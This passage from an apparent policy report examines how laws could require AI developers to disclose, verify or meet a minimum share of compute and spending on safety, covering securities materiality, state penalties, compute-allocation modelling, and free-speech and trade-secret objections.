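The second standard, from 2024, applies to financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. It requires companies to split each main expense line into categories such as employee pay, depreciation and purchases of inventory. These categories show what a company bought but not why. For example, a developer that spends $10 billion on research and development, including $600 million on safety, might report $3 billion of pay, $2 billion of depreciation and $5 billion of other costs, with some of the safety spending in each.

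Securities law also requires companies to disclose certain material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that for uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. A $200 million cut to a developer's safety budget may be too small to matter to investors as a cost. But if the cut raised the annual chance of a $300 billion accident from 0.1% to 0.3%, the expected annual loss would grow by $600 million. Nobody can establish those probabilities, so the developer could reasonably argue that the cut wasn't material.

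| Law or rule | Does it ask for safety spending? | Who reports, and to whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Large frontier developers, to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No, but the office might try to add it | Large frontier developers, to the public and the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
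| Illinois SB 315 | No | Large frontier developers, to the public and state agencies | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | It requires appropriate resources but no published amount | Signatories, mainly to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| US securities rules | Only if it is material or managers track it as a significant expense | Listed companies, to the public | Damages, fines and prison |

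The state penalties are too small to deter a valuable lie by themselves. In the earlier example, a false claim about safety testing was worth $20 million to a developer. A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter that lie even if the state was certain to detect it. New York's original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. With an 80% chance of detection, the $30 million penalty would have had an expected cost of $24 million, enough to deter a repeat offender. The amended $3 million penalty has an expected cost of $2.4 million.

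The European maximum is much larger. A developer with revenue of $33 billion could be fined 3% of it, or about $1 billion, so even a 5% chance of paying the maximum has an expected cost of $50 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though, and this fine is for misleading the regulator rather than customers.

### Proposals for disclosure

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that companies could disclose their quarterly compute spending, broken down into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, safety work and inference, so that investors can see how a company balances innovation, safety and efficiency. Of the proposals, this one comes closest to making the share spent on safety public.

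The categories overlap, however. Tomei and colleagues describe post-training as including safety work such as audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a developer uses 4 of its 100 units of compute for a dedicated safety team and 20 for post-training, of which 6 go to red-teaming. It could report a safety share of 4%, or 10% if it counts the red-teaming. Tomei and colleagues warn that inconsistent measures have allowed superficial compliance in environmental investing, and they hope standard disclosures would prevent the same in AI. A standard would have to specify which category red-teaming belongs in.

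In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that some AI developers report confidentially to the federal government on how far AI has automated their research and development. The requirement would apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file reports quarterly and report any major change within four business days. The reports would cover four categories of work, but only the category for safety, evaluation and oversight would have a public summary, because ARI considers it less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public.

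ARI wants the reports to rely on measures that auditors can check, including the share of compute in each category that goes to autonomous AI work. In the safety category, this share measures how much of the research is automated, not how much safety research the developer does. A developer that uses 10 units of compute for safety research, 6 of them for autonomous AI work, would report 60%. A developer that uses only 1 unit could report the same figure. To show which developer does more, the public summary would need to include the amount of compute, or at least safety's share of all research.

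ARI would also require figures on how much of the AI's work people review. These figures would help readers judge the claim that humans supervise a developer's agents. Readers can't confirm that claim from total safety spending.

Strauss and colleagues propose adding AI to existing securities filings. They examined 7,856 AI-related announcements that US companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025, and used an AI model to classify the tone of those with enough readable text. About two thirds of the classified announcements were positive, and safety rarely came up. The proposal would require companies to announce material AI incidents within four business days, as they already must for cyberattacks. Companies would also explain in each annual report how they use AI, who oversees it and what controls are in place. The proposal doesn't call for a safety budget, but the annual section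 would be a natural place for one.

They also want to make it harder for large companies to avoid these filings by staying private. A company generally has to register once it has 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't meet certain tests of income or wealth. An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder however many people put money into it, so 5,000 people who invest through 100 vehicles count as 100 shareholders. Anthropic has since gone public, so this change would matter most for developers that remain private.

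The audited compute accounts proposed by Dean and by Larsen and Lifland would give outsiders a more detailed view. In the most demanding version, developers would publish audited totals every day. That would remove most of the reporting delay that lets developers gain from racing in secret, but it would also show rivals when a large training run began. The daily share of compute used for safety would be hard to interpret, since it would fall sharply whenever such a run started, even if the safety team's work hadn't changed.

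### Requiring a minimum share

A disclosure mandate lets a developer spend 1% on safety as long as it reports 1%, whereas a minimum share could require it to spend more. Bengio and colleagues call for a third of research budgets to go to safety. A government could make that share a legal minimum, but enforcing it would take much more intrusive checks than a disclosure rule needs.

Suppose a developer uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for safety, as Anthropic's July figure suggests. To raise that share to a third without adding compute, it would have to increase safety compute to 33 units and cut everything else from 94 to 67. If it kept the 94 units, it would need 47 units for safety, almost eight times as many as before.

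A minimum share also does not specify which other use of compute has to shrink. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, proposes minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for transparent safety research, and a monthly limit on risk. Gan uses a model based on the project's worked example to ask whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research.

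The developer starts with the same split of compute as the labs in the racing model, which leaves 45% for customers. It takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the best human experts. The danger of losing control grows with capability. Part of it builds up each month a model is in use, and part comes from each increase in capability, however slow. A regulator tries to minimise the total risk while limiting how much service customers lose, and it won't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

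Suppose the regulator wants to raise the safety share from 5% to 25%. If customers give up the compute, their share falls to 25% and capability arrives on schedule. If capability research gives it up, its share falls from 50% to 30%. Gan assumes in his main example that the pace of research depends on the square root of the compute it uses, so the pace becomes

√(30/50) = 0.77

of what it was. The developer's compute also doubles every six months, which partly makes up for the cut. The final level of capability arrives after about 21 months instead of 18.

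The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to the existing models for longer. Customers must also wait longer for the best model and for the compute that capability research will free up when it finishes. Gan finds that this wait determines whether it is better to take compute for extra safety work from customers or from capability research. In his baseline, the compute should come from customers alone if they will get more than 63.5% of all compute after the research is finished. If they will get less, a delay harms them little, and some should come from capability research too.

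Real developers may put more of their compute into research than Gan assumes in his baseline. He calculates that capability research becomes the cheaper source in any case if it starts with more than about 64% of compute. He found that one lab put 73% of its compute spending toward purposes other than serving paying customers, but not all of that was capability research, so the lab may still be below 64%.

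If customers can lose no more than about two months' worth of average service, the best policy that takes compute only from them cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. In both cases, the model's cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − probability), falls by almost half. The policy gives safety more compute relative to customers early on, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger.

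The model has only one developer, and the 12-month limit on delay stands in for its rivals. In the companion model with three competing labs, a similar increase in safety shares led them to speed up their capability research. More importantly for a disclosure law, the model assumes that the regulator knows exactly how the developer uses its compute. A real developer could meet a 25% minimum by relabelling 20 percentage points of capability research as safety, without making anything safer. Gan acknowledges that safety and capability research are hard to tell apart. He also finds that little is lost by committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability. Mixed training is therefore a problem for the policy as well as for the measurement.

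The model can help a government decide what developers should disclose, even if the government never sets a minimum. A rise in the safety share of compute from 5% to 25% means different things depending on whether the added compute came from serving customers or from capability research. Developers should therefore report the shares for safety, customers and capability research.

### Comparing the disclosure designs

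| Design | What it counts | Who checks it | Who sees it | How often | Penalty for a false figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomei and colleagues | Compute spending on five uses, including safety | Not specified | Investors and other market participants | Quarterly | Not specified |
| ARI | Compute for autonomous AI research, by category, and human review | Government or accredited examiners, when a report warrants it | Government, with a public summary for safety | Quarterly, plus major changes within four business days | For knowingly false statements |
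| Strauss and colleagues | AI incidents, oversight and controls | Securities regulator | Public | Yearly, plus incidents within four business days | Existing securities law |
| Public compute accounts | Compute by purpose | Outside auditor | Public | Up to daily | Varies |

Tomei and colleagues ask for the most useful figure but don't say how anyone would verify it. ARI proposes a better system for collecting and checking figures, but for a different purpose. A law could combine the two proposals by requiring developers to report to a regulator each quarter how much compute they used for customers, capability research, mixed training, safety research, evaluations and monitoring. Developers would also have to report staff numbers, because human review uses so little compute. The regulator could then publish audited shares for each developer, perhaps a few months later.

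ARI's rule on penalties seems sensible for such a law. It would punish knowingly false statements but protect a developer that finds and corrects its own mistakes in good faith. That protection would make strict enforcement less likely to discourage voluntary reports. The penalty should also grow with revenue, as in Europe, or the largest developers could treat it as a minor expense.

### Objections

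Developers may object that the figures would reveal trade secrets. Tomei and colleagues point to drug companies, which disclose their research spending and trial methods while protecting their formulas. But drug companies can also rely on patents, which an AI developer can't get for the discovery that a certain kind of training deserves more compute. The objection is fairly strong for a detailed breakdown of capability research and weaker for a budget line such as "monitoring", which reveals little about how to build a better model. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from their public documents if they describe what they left out and why, and requires them to keep the unredacted versions for five years. A spending law could do the same and also let the regulator see the unredacted version.

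In the United States, developers could also argue that a mandate violates their freedom of speech. Courts apply a lenient test to many commercial disclosures, following *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

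In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied a much stricter test because the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on controversial subjects.

A statement that a developer used 2 units of compute for tests before release is much closer to Ohio's fact about court costs than to an opinion about hate speech. The word "safety" is riskier, because a developer could say that a law which excluded its mixed training from "safety spending" forced it to endorse the government's side of a real dispute. The law would be easier to defend if it required developers to report compute and staff by specified activity, without making them describe the total as safe, adequate or responsible.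 Even then, a developer might argue that the lenient test doesn't apply because its internal budget isn't information about the service it sells. A minimum share would largely avoid this objection because it regulates conduct rather than speech, but companies would probably challenge it on other grounds.

The burden of compliance depends mostly on the developer's size. If record-keeping and audits take 20 people at $500,000 a year each, they cost $10 million a year. For a developer that spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute, as Anthropic recently did, that is about 0.03% of compute spending. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, it is 2% of revenue, which could be serious. A law could let smaller developers report once a year with a simpler audit. It could also make developers pay for the regulator's work, as RAISE does by charging large developers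 for the cost of administering the act.

A published average might also become a target, as India's 2% rule seems to have done for companies already spending more. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing spending on each activity separately, without an industry average or a ranking. Journalists and investors would still calculate averages, but they would find it harder to agree on one number. Publishing test results next to the spending figures would also help, because a developer with above-average spending could show shareholders what the spending achieved.

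ARI suggests a different remedy for safety standards. The government could raise the minimum when a developer shows that stronger precautions are feasible. A similar rule for spending would stop a low average from becoming permanent. A careful developer might welcome the rule because its rivals would have to catch up. But if it expected an even higher minimum the following year, it might spend less or report less of what it spent.
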